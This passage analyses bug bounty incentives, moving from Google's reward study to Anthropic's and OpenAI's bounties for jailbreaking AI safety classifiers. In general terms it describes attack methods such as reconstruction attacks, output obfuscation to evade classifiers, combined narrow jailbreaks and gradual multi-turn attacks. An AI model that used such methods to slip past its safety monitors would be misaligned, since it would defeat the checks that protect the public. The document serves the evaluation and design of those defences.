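The elasticity estimate also depends on which measure of reward is used. Researchers see the published rewards when they decide what to attack, while the average payment depends partly on what they find. In the comparison programs, average payments rose by 76% although published rewards stayed the same. When researchers move from bugs with low rewards to bugs with high rewards, the average payment for all bugs rises even if published rewards don't change, which makes the elasticity for the total look lower. The Tier 0 elasticity would be about 4 if measured against the 222% rise in the top published reward.

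A company that raises rewards also pays more to people who would have reported anyway, so each extra bug costs more when elasticity is low. Google's monthly spending on Tier 0 bugs rose from about $2,500 to about $55,000. If the new rewards caused the whole increase, each extra bug cost around $17,600, or 2.4 times the old average payment. The total number of bugs rose by a little over a third, which at an elasticity of 0.21 implies that average payments rose by 170% or more. On the same assumption, each extra bug cost between seven and eight times the old average. A general pay rise is therefore an expensive way to get more reports, and Google gained mainly from the small number of top-tier bugs.

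Even that gain may have been partly temporary. In data through September 2025, the total kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining ones may have been harder to find. If so, the higher rewards used up the bugs that were easier to find, and an elasticity measured over the first six months would overstate how many bugs the same rewards could bring in every year.

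### Who responded

Wang and colleagues call anyone who had submitted a report before the change a veteran, and anyone who first submitted one afterwards a newcomer. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after July 2024. Some decline is normal, because people leave or run out of ideas, and this one was not unusually large. But the veterans' contribution to Tier 0 and high-merit bugs rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new rewards redirected veterans' efforts. The relative decline of Tier 2 bugs fits that conclusion, but there is no record of how veterans spent their time.

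Most of the rise in the total came from newcomers, because a small group of them found several valid bugs in their first six months, including top-tier ones. The number of people joining each month hardly changed in 2024, and the great majority of newcomers never found a valid bug. Higher pay may have attracted more skilled people, persuaded similar people to work harder, or drawn specialists from other companies' programs. The records don't cover researchers' backgrounds or their work elsewhere, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

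Wang and colleagues distinguish professional researchers from incidental ones. For professionals, bug hunting is a significant activity and often a major source of income. They compare Google's rewards with what other work pays, so a higher reward can lead them to change targets or switch from another program. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using a product for work or for fun. The reward has to be large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but tripling it will not triple the number of bugs they find. Most participants are probably incidental, which would explain why a large increase in rewards brought in so few additional people.

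The distinction is an interpretation, since nobody asked the 487 researchers how they made their living. The paper mentions another possible explanation, that researchers may already have been finding nearly all the easy bugs. If so, extra pay could not produce many more of them, whatever the researchers' motives.

If the distinction is right, it affects how a company should interpret its reports. Incidental researchers mostly report flaws they happen to run into, while what professionals report depends much more on the rewards offered. Raising the top rewards brings in more work from professionals, so the company learns more about flaws in its most sensitive products, but its reports as a whole become less representative of what an ordinary user would encounter.

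### The much lower estimate from HackerOne

Before the Google paper, the standard estimate came from *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), which analysed over 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs, covering more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. Its median elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 suggested that money hardly mattered, and the paper concluded that finders are "largely motivated by non-monetary factors" such as reputation, experience and altruism.

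Their estimate comes from regressing a program's monthly number of valid reports on the natural logarithm of its average bounty, controlling for the program's age, how quickly it resolves reports and other characteristics. The coefficient on the bounty was about 0.79, or 0.68 when they compared each program only with itself over time. With the larger coefficient, doubling the bounty would bring about 0.55 extra reports a month (0.79 × ln 2). Dividing the coefficients by the median program's four reports a month gives elasticities of 0.20 and 0.17.

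One possible reason for the gap between 0.2 and 7.24 is that the programs pay very different amounts. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367, compared with an average of $7,417 for a Tier 0 bug at Google before the increase. Doubling a few hundred dollars is unlikely to persuade a professional to spend months on a difficult target. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers barely respond to price, while the best finders, who have plenty of other opportunities, respond more.

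Flaws in the HackerOne estimate may also contribute. Sridhar and Ng could not control for severity, and say this probably makes their figure too low. When a program receives only a few severe bugs in a month, its average bounty is high and its report count is low, which makes it look as though higher pay produces fewer reports. They used statistical techniques to reduce reverse causation for the launch of new programs and the time taken to resolve reports, but not for the bounty. A company that raises its bounties because it is getting fewer reports would therefore also lower the estimate.

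The most convincing explanation is simpler and rests on how the bugs were counted. When Wang and colleagues counted every bug equally, as Sridhar and Ng had counted every report, Google's figure was 0.21, almost the same as the earlier result, even though it came from a different company with much higher rewards. Some of that agreement may be luck, because Google's interval is wide. But it suggests that the two papers conflict less than they seem to, and that a small response in the total can hide a large one in an expensive category that makes up only a few percent of reports.

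Oyama and colleagues take the HackerOne estimate to mean that "even large bounty increases produce little additional supply", and infer that companies cannot use higher rewards to make up for rules that deter finders. The Google data are consistent with this for the total number of bugs, but suggest it is wrong for the most valuable bugs, which a company would most want to win back.

### Applying the results to jailbreaks

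The result most likely to carry over to jailbreak bounties is that skilled finders consider rewards when choosing targets. If a developer hypothetically pays $25,000 for a jailbreak about biological weapons and $2,000 for one about fraud, it should expect the best attackers to work on biology. Anthropic has changed its reward schedule for jailbreaks, and OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in 2026, so comparisons of either company's reports over time have to account for changes in rewards.

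Higher rewards may be less effective at revealing new jailbreak techniques. A software flaw is specific to the service that contains it, so a researcher who switches from an ordinary application to a sensitive one has to find a different flaw. Someone with a working jailbreak strategy can often reuse it on another subject. Paying more for biology could therefore change the subject of most reports without changing the methods. A developer that wants unfamiliar methods would need to pay for them directly, and the Google study has no tier for that. Its high-merit label comes closest because it often reflects novelty, but reviewers assign it after a report is submitted, so finders cannot know in advance whether they will receive it.

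Restricting who can take part could also weaken the response to a higher reward. Google's program was open to anyone, and a few productive newcomers supplied much of the increase. In an invitation-only program, a higher reward can make the existing group work harder or change targets, but it can't bring in specialists who weren't invited. The program could then miss many severe jailbreaks if only a few people can find them, as seems to be the case with Tier 0 bugs.

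Incidental finders may matter more for jailbreaks than for software, because an ordinary user can get a forbidden answer by accident without knowing how to program. Higher top rewards would bring in few extra reports from them, especially if the rules require an attack to work on a long list of questions. A small payment and a simple form might bring in more, and their reports would probably be closer to the everyday mix of attacks than reports from people who choose what to look for by its reward.

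The tapering of Tier 0 bugs is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Jailbreak fixes are less final than software repairs, and each new model gives attackers a new target. High rewards might therefore keep producing reports for longer, though some could be variants of one strategy.

All of these comparisons come from a period when people did most of the searching. Wang and colleagues note that their 2024 data predate the release of AI bug-hunting tools, and that the number of newcomers rose in 2025, possibly because such tools made it easier to start. By July 2026, Google was using AI to find, sort and patch bugs in Chrome (Google, *Stronger with every update*, 2026). It cut Chrome's rewards in May of that year and partly reversed the cuts in October, when it quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption flaws to $2,000 (Gangwar, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, 2026).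 Also in October, it stopped taking product reports in its open-source program, one of the study's two comparison programs, after a surge of automated submissions (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

Automation could make the total number of reports depend far more on the size of rewards than it did in 2024. People who find bugs by chance cannot choose to find more, but someone running an automated search, whether for bugs or jailbreaks, can buy more computing time whenever the expected reward exceeds its cost. Small rewards for easy attacks, which had little effect on people who found bugs by chance, might then attract a great many reports.

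## Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

Google raised its main rewards in a single month and had records from before and after. Anthropic's jailbreak bounties are harder to interpret because the company changed the rewards, test questions and defences between 2024 and 2026, often at the same time. But it has published counts of attempts and successful attacks for most of the bounties, and they all emphasised universal jailbreaks, which earned the top reward for most of the period.

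### The defence under attack

Most of the bounties tested constitutional classifiers. To build them, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of principles that defines which content is acceptable (a recipe for mustard, for example) and which is forbidden (a recipe for mustard gas). Claude then generates many requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates some of them, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds a fixed set of harmless queries so that the classifiers learn not to block too much. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it appeared, without access to the request.

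The classifiers cover only the subjects in their constitution, which for most of the bounties were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Getting Claude to help with fraud would not have revealed a flaw in the classifiers, and Anthropic did not ask for such attacks in these bounties.

### From no winners to four

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited people with a record of finding jailbreaks to apply for early access to an unreleased system. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs, although Anthropic was already rewarding invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models. A single strategy had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden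 questions to earn the full $15,000.

Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. Anthropic could not release the prototype they attacked in that form because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A filter that blocks more requests of every kind is harder to get past, so the result is weaker evidence about the classifiers that ordinary users would later meet.

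Even for the prototype, finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours does not rule out that participants could have found one with more time. If they found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000. The campaign is therefore good evidence against rates much higher than that, but not against one per 2,000 or 5,000 hours.

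Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The participant count probably leaves out people who failed the first question, since Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it. Only four passed the eighth, all on the sixth or seventh day.

Anthropic announced no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The successes came after the offer, but clearing eight levels takes time, so the timing doesn't show that the money caused them. Under the announced rules, two of the four who succeeded would have earned nothing, but Anthropic paid them anyway, bringing the total to $55,000.

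One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another's jailbreak borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on feeding the model parts of the answer for the last one. The other two passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

The argument for paying mainly for universal attacks, as Sharma and colleagues reasoned, is that a non-expert needs reliable help at nearly every stage of a weapons project, which a narrow jailbreak can't provide. But two people got all eight answers by combining narrow jailbreaks. An automated grader helped them by comparing each answer with one from an unguarded model and immediately reporting whether it was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could only check an answer by trying to follow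 it. A non-expert would therefore struggle to know which parts of the combined answers to trust, so the argument still holds, though it is weaker for attackers who have some expertise.

The grader made the demo easier than a real attack, and so did Anthropic's decision to leave the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have updated them after noticing a successful technique. The grader also mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, although Anthropic estimated that fixing this would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

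Participants found a universal jailbreak in the demo system and none in the 2024 prototype, but these results are compatible with equally strong defences, even before allowing for the different number of questions. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the prototype's 3,000 hours of testing would produce 0.8 on average, and none about 44% of the time.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 and again limited entry to invited researchers, saying a limited group let it respond to submissions promptly. Members of the 2024 group could take part, and others could apply. The 2024 announcement had mentioned cybersecurity alongside weapons, but this one covered only weapons. It also asked for "verified" universal jailbreaks and dropped the word "novel".

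When that campaign ended, participants moved to a new one that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. At the same time, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats that people had seen on social media or public forums. This partly fills the gap that a novelty rule leaves for already public jailbreaks, although the announcement does not mention a reward.

### Twenty-one high-risk attacks

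*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four systems. The oldest had separate classifiers for requests and answers. Its replacement, the exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The two-stage system saves money by screening every conversation with a small classifier and passing suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which tests the model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates as it writes) and takes very little compute.

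Anthropic's researchers called an attack "high-risk" if it drew adequate answers to more than five of eight target questions. Language models graded each answer by listing the key points for that question and checking how many the answer contained. An answer was adequate if it scored at least half as high as one from an unguarded model.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per million queries | Answered all eight |
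|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The number of these attacks that were universal depends on which of the paper's two definitions is used. A footnote defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the questions. Six out of eight is a majority, so all 21 high-risk attacks would seem to qualify if they worked consistently. But the paper uses a stricter definition, answering all eight questions, when it reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system. The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but it ties with the two-stage system under the stricter definition,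 since no participant answered all eight questions on either.

The paper concludes that the exchange classifier was substantially more robust than the separate classifiers. The reasoning behind the design is plausible, but the bounty counts only weakly support that conclusion. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would yield about 4.2 high-risk attacks on average (226 × 13/695). Two or fewer would then occur by chance about 21% of the time, or 25% after allowing for uncertainty in the older rate, which is based on only 13 attacks.

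At the older rate, participants would also have found about 10.6 high-risk attacks on the two-stage system and 3.7 on the production system, but they found five and one. With the same allowance, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 11% and 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Participants found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with a predicted 18.6, and chance would produce a shortfall of that size only about 4% or 5% of the time. The newer systems were therefore probably harder to break as a group, but the counts give little basis for ranking them against each other. At the two-stage system's rate, for example, participants in the production campaign would have found at most one high-risk attack nearly half the time.

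No attack got the production system to answer all eight questions, but this is even weaker evidence of improvement. Participants found four such attacks on the oldest system. At that rate, a campaign the size of the production one would find 1.1 on average, and would find none about one time in three.

All of these calculations treat queries as independent attempts, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the production campaign, participants sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Many must have been small variations on the same idea. The number of distinct ideas would better show how thoroughly participants searched, but nobody has published it.

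The query totals also exclude anyone who had 5% or fewer of their queries blocked by the classifiers. Anthropic's researchers applied this filter because some people were using their free access for other purposes. The filter could also exclude a very skilled attacker who seldom triggered the classifiers, and more people would count as attackers if the classifiers were stricter.

Discovery times are also hard to compare. They are the finders' own estimates and leave out everyone who failed. The four people who answered all eight questions on the oldest system reported an average of 27 hours, and the one who did so against the exchange classifier reported 100. Finders reported an average of 33 hours for high-risk attacks on the two-stage system and 30 hours for the only one on the production system. Participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system for every high-risk attack found, about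 58 times what the successful finder reported.

The paper notes that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time among the four systems. But the production system had only one discovery, so its minimum was also its average. With 13 discoveries, the fastest will usually be much quicker than a typical one, even if the system is just as hard to break.

### What the new rules rewarded

Anthropic rewrote the bounty's rules before testing the two-stage system and kept the new rules for the production system. It raised the maximum payment to $35,000, increased payments for universal attacks and reduced them for attacks that got the model to answer only a few questions. It did not publish the full list of payments.

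| Questions answered | Old payment | New payment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12,500 | $8,750 |
| 8 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Gain from extending the attack | $12,500 | $26,250 |

Suppose someone has an attack that works on four questions and thinks that another 40 hours of work would give a 20% chance of extending it to all eight. The expected payoff for that work is about $63 an hour under the old prices and $131 under the new ones, so more people will keep going. People who doubt they can get beyond four questions have less reason to start, or to write up what they have. The new prices should therefore produce more broad attacks and fewer narrow ones, regardless of how common each type is in real misuse. Anthropic expects narrow jailbreaks to be far more common, at least for its newer cyber safeguards, where it predicts many minor ones.

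Anthropic also began multiplying the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. If the multiplier compounds, eight such answers raise the reward by almost half. Many jailbreaks make the model less capable. The paper reports tests of two attacks that broke up requests and disguised the answers, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. The multiplier gives finders their only financial reason to improve an answer that already has half the full detail. It therefore favours attacks that leave the model's abilities intact, which are also the most useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

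Anthropic also gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. It found that this improved the quality of submissions, and the samples should reduce the number of reports that fail because the finder misjudged how much detail was needed. They may also encourage finders to seek answers that match the rubric. An answer can contain half of the listed points and still be useless in practice, and a finder who has seen the rubrics will know better how to produce such an answer.

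Replacing four of the eight target questions favours strategies that generalise, because someone who had spent weeks tuning an attack to the old questions would have to show that it worked on new ones. The old questions and their rubrics became practice material. The replacement also makes results from before and after it harder to compare, because the new questions may be easier or harder to get answered.

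Participants had previously received credits to pay for their queries, and some people misused them. The new rules instead gave participants free access to a special version of the model. That removes one reason to join for people who have no interest in attacking the classifiers. The new rules also required participants to document how they developed each attack. This gives Anthropic better data, but it adds work for anyone who found something by luck or wants to submit a minor result.

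Some of these changes, such as the higher maximum and the practice material, should increase the number of high-risk attacks, while others could reduce it. The two-stage system had almost exactly the same rate of high-risk attacks as the exchange classifier, which the paper presents as a sign that the less compute-intensive design was just as robust. The rates could also match because the two-stage system was weaker but the incentives to attack it were less effective, or because it was stronger but its attackers were better motivated. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because the rules, half the questions and the classifiers all changed between the two campaigns.

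The two comparisons within each set of rules are also imperfect, because the guarded model changed along with the defence. The paper argues that this matters little for the exchange classifier, since earlier work found that the classifiers account for most of a system's robustness. The participants may also have changed. Some had been attacking Anthropic's classifiers since 2024 and could have become better at it or run out of ideas, as Maillart and colleagues think researchers do in software bounties. Running out of ideas would lower the rate of discovery from one campaign to the next even if the defences stayed the same.

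### Jailbreaks the bounty missed

Participants in the bounty sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without finding a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, though they needed "substantial effort and automated tools". The footnote does not name the experts, give the hours they worked, or specify which definition of universal it uses. It probably uses the stricter one, because it qualifies a sentence about answering all the target questions. Under the looser definition, bounty participants had also found five universal jailbreaks.

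A large bounty with a top reward of $35,000 found no full universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, even though people could find them. This is the paper's most useful result for interpreting a bounty that finds nothing.

One likely reason is that the participants' time was split among many short efforts. They spent an average of about 16 hours each in the 2024 campaign and about 11 in the February demo. The people who broke all eight questions on the later systems reported an average of 27 hours in one campaign and 100 in another. If an attack takes one person 200 hours of continuous work, a hundred people who each stop after 16 hours will never find it, even though they work 1,600 hours in total. A team of specialists can keep working for longer, and automated tools let it try far more variations per hour.

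Pay also affects who takes part. A full $35,000 reward for the one high-risk attack on the production system would have averaged about $20 per hour that participants spent on the campaign, before any payments for lesser attacks. The February demo paid about $15 an hour, and would have paid $8 if Anthropic had kept to the announced prizes. These rates may be enough for people who enjoy the challenge, but someone who can build automated attack tools could earn much more elsewhere with less risk. The bounty would therefore tend to miss the people most likely to find universal jailbreaks.

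Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* emphasises that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak of the production system. After the bounty on the two-stage system, and before counting the outside experts, Anthropic could have written the same about that system, based on almost three times as many queries. The production system may well be stronger, and the paper thanks several expert organisations for testing "various versions" of the classifiers. But it does not report how much expert effort went into the production version, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret.

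A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak still has some value. Anthropic's stated aim is to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, and it does not expect to eliminate them. Hundreds of thousands of failed queries by motivated people are decent evidence that no universal jailbreak is easy to find. That is reassuring about an amateur working alone, but less so if an expert publishes a jailbreak, because the amateur can then copy it without having to find one.

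### How far the bounties shaped the redesign

Anthropic justifies its approach partly by the dangers of universal jailbreaks and partly by timing. Outsiders attack a system before its release, when the company can still change it, and testing in private keeps successful methods from spreading. Fixed questions and a common grading method also make results easier to check than claims made in public. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere, according to Eduard Kovacs of the news site SecurityWeek. A company has an interest in playing down such claims, but outsiders have no good way to judge who is right without agreed questions and a model without safeguards for comparison.

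One could also argue that the bounties improved the defences. Anthropic replaced its separate classifiers with an exchange classifier because it found that they were vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker splits harmful material into pieces that each look harmless and has the model put them back together. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier that sees only the answer doesn't recognise it. The exchange classifier sees the answer together with the request that asked for the disguise, which makes the disguised answer easier to recognise.

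The bounties may deserve some of the credit for this, but the paper attributes it to "additional testing" and does not say how much of that testing took place under the bounty. The best evidence for the bounties' role is the February 2025 demo. Anthropic's list of the most successful strategies in the demo included encoding text to get past the output classifier and replacing harmful words with innocent ones, both of which resemble output obfuscation. The demo therefore exposed at least part of the weakness almost a year before the paper appeared. The list is less clear about reconstruction attacks, which may have come from internal testers, outside experts or one of the 13 high-risk attacks on the old system.

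Human red-teamers also supplied data for building and testing the new classifiers. To compare designs, Anthropic's researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract information about weapons, keeping only those from people whose work had never been used in training. This sensibly guards against testing a classifier on a person's favourite technique after training on it, but it does not help with techniques that none of the red-teamers used. If most of them were working for the bounty, which seems likely, people in both the training and test groups faced the same rewards and had the same reasons to avoid certain attacks.

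A less expected benefit of the testing was finding that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. An attacker can get past even a good classifier if an error keeps it from running properly. People attacking the complete system can encounter such errors, which automated tests of the classifier alone would miss.

### A bounty for help with hacking

Anthropic extended the approach to cyberattacks in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes an ongoing bounty run with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. Invited participants attacked Fable 5, while the public attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with nearly the same safeguards. By early June, the public had found the two narrow jailbreaks already described, both on what Anthropic, quoted by SC Media, calls "simpler, more dual-use tasks", meaning tasks that also have legitimate uses.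 Invited participants had made 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak in this setting unlocks most or all of a series of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or developing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that earlier models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. Otherwise, an attack might get past the filters and still fail because the model couldn't do the task.

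The rules gave participants more freedom than a list of questions does, letting them write the model's standing instructions, send several prompts during one task and connect other tools, including other AI models. But the model under attack had to do all the key intellectual work. This restriction makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds, since otherwise a participant could claim the reward for a task that another model had completed. It also means that the bounty doesn't pay for an attack that criminals could still use, in which a weaker, unguarded model does most of the work and Fable 5 supplies a few difficult steps that look harmless on their own.

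The public side of the bounty also tests whether attacks transfer between models. An attack that exploits the shared classifier should work on both models, but the probe depends on the internal activations of the model it guards, so Anthropic trained a separate one for the substitute, Opus 4.8. Members of the public could therefore miss a weakness that exists only in Fable 5's probe, or find one that exists only in Opus 4.8's.

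The jailbreak that led to the June 2026 export controls was not universal, and it came from Amazon researchers working outside the bounty. Anthropic described it as minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Universality may be a good guide to how much harm a jailbreak could do, but it did not predict which jailbreak would have the largest consequences for Anthropic.

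Anthropic's next offer was less selective, covering any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. The HackerOne program opened around the time Anthropic restored access to the model. The announcements do not mention a reward. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, universality is one of four measures rather than a condition of entry. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth but can still receive a high overall rating if, for example, it reveals a new, critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on.

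The scale would need adjusting before Anthropic could use it to set rewards. Public jailbreaks score higher than confidential ones, so rewards based on the scale would be higher for finders who published an attack before reporting it.

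## OpenAI's private bounties for biology jailbreaks

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has run private bounties for jailbreaks on biological risks since July 2025. It offers one large prize for a universal jailbreak and, since April 2026, has made no firm promise to pay for anything less. Anthropic, by contrast, pays graded sums for attacks that work on only some of its questions. Participants in OpenAI's bounties need its approval and must sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders know much more about the rules than about the results.

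### How the rules changed

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 to the first participant whose single prompt got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for jailbreaking GPT-5, but the attack had to work "without prompting moderation".

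OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April 2026. It cut the questions from ten to five, no longer mentioned chemistry, and dropped the $10,000 prize. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing program and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5, September 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Standing program, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
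| Questions | 10 | 10 | 5 | Not announced |
| Universal jailbreak | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| All answers, using several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Must avoid moderation | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not announced |
| Main prize for first success only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The three earlier sets of rules reserve the main prize for "the first true universal jailbreak". The July announcement says only "a universal jailbreak", which could mean that OpenAI now pays everyone who finds one. It could also be loose wording, since the announcement presents the $50,000 as an increase in the existing reward. A single prize would be a poor fit for a program with no end date, because participants would have little left to win after the first success. OpenAI could offer a new prize for each model or after each fix, but the announcement mentions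 neither.

GPT-5.5 remained eligible until July 27, when GPT-5.6 became the only target. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models with different defences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the internal activations of the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra, but not those of Luna, the cheapest. If all three are eligible, participants have a reason to attack Luna, and their reports could reveal little about the extra defences on Sol.

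OpenAI promised to tell participants when the scope changes, so outsiders may not learn which models are eligible. In late October, its public announcement (OpenAI, 2026) still listed only GPT-5.6 as the target, although OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

### Which attacks could win under the GPT-5.5 rules

OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report it published with the model, that the bounty tests whether "a reproducible, universal jailbreak exists" after release, so that the company can fix it quickly. Most of the rules suit that aim, but they leave many attacks without a guaranteed reward.

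The rules require one prompt, whereas the system card describes "a single jailbreak strategy", which is broader. A strategy might involve rewriting the attack for each question, by hand or with another AI model. Read literally, the rules exclude this because they admit only text that someone can reuse unchanged. They also exclude combinations of narrow jailbreaks, which two of the four people who passed all eight levels of Anthropic's 2025 demo relied on.

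The prompt has to work on all five questions. If it has an 80% chance of working on each, independently of the others, it will pass all five about 33% of the time, compared with 11% for ten questions. Halving the number of questions therefore makes the prize easier to win, if the new questions are no harder. It also makes a win weaker evidence that the prompt is universal. A prompt that works on only 55% of questions has a 5% chance of passing a five-question test but only a 0.25% chance of passing a ten-question one.

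Participants must start from a clean chat, with no earlier messages. Together with the one-prompt rule, this seems to exclude attacks that build up gradually over a long conversation. OpenAI tests for those itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. But OpenAI derived those attackers from its own red teaming, so they may miss gradual attacks that only an outsider would think of.

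The ban on triggering moderation means an attack has to get past OpenAI's monitoring as well as the model's own training. In GPT-5.6, for example, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model examines them and blocks dangerous answers. An attack that gets a forbidden answer out of the model but sets off the monitor is much less useful to a criminal. But it still reveals a weakness in the model that becomes dangerous if someone later finds a way past the monitor.

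SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that this rule could hide. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI, tested an early variant of the model with the separate biological classifiers turned off. The variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a bounty participant who sent the same requests to the complete system would not have found the weakness.

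Finally, the attack had to work in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI did not explain this choice. An attack that worked only in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API could not win the main prize, even if far more people could have used it there. The rule may also have discouraged biologists who do not use coding tools. The July announcement does not limit the standing program to a particular product.

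These restrictions are well justified because a single prompt that works in a new conversation is easy for OpenAI's staff to reproduce and, if it leaks, easy for a novice to copy. OpenAI's biological threat model covers two groups, novices and experts.

However, the same threat model makes the bounty's coverage look incomplete. OpenAI expects people seeking biological weapons to probe its models persistently for information that also has legitimate uses. Like Anthropic, it worries less about a single dangerous answer than about sustained help. A universal jailbreak could give an attacker that help, so the bounty tests part of the threat. But an attacker might also get it without a universal jailbreak, by spreading a project over many conversations with requests that each look harmless. The main prize gives participants no reason to look for attacks of this kind.

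### The value of a prize for the first success

Suppose ten equally able people enter, with a 20% chance that at least one succeeds. OpenAI's expected payout is 20% of $25,000, or $5,000, which is $500 per entrant. With a $50,000 prize and the same odds, it would be $1,000 per entrant.

If a serious attempt takes 40 hours, those figures work out to $12.50 and $25 an hour. The prize would have to be at least $100,000 to cover the time of someone who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. Someone who already has an automated attack tool and needs only four hours to try it on the new model would earn the equivalent of $125 an hour, even at the old prize.

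That person probably has a better chance of winning too. If one entrant's existing method accounts for half of the 20% chance, that entrant's expected winnings from the $25,000 prize are $2,500, while the other nine expect about $278 each. The prize therefore appeals most to people with a method ready to try. Their reports can show whether an old technique still works, but the prize gives others little financial reason to spend months developing a new one.

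The damage done by paying only the first winner depends on how many people are likely to succeed. If each of *n* entrants has an independent chance *q* of finding a universal jailbreak, and *V* is the prize, each expects

*V* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*] / *n*

In the example with ten equal entrants, each entrant's chance of success, *q*, is about 2.2%. If OpenAI paid everyone who succeeded, each entrant would expect about $552. Paying only the first reduces that by only 9%, so the expected payoff in a small program is low mainly because the task is difficult. With 100 such entrants, the chance that somebody succeeds rises to 89%, but each person's expected payoff falls to $223, about 60% less than if every success earned the prize. A small, invitation-only program avoids most of this loss but has fewer people searching for jailbreaks.

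Entrants don't know *n* or *q*, and the public rules don't specify whether OpenAI tells them when someone has won. An entrant could spend weeks pursuing a prize that someone else has already won.

People enter contests with poor expected pay because they enjoy the challenge, want to reduce the danger, or hope to build a reputation. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement weakens the last motive because it covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A winner who cannot describe the attack gets much less professional credit for it, so the prize money matters more.

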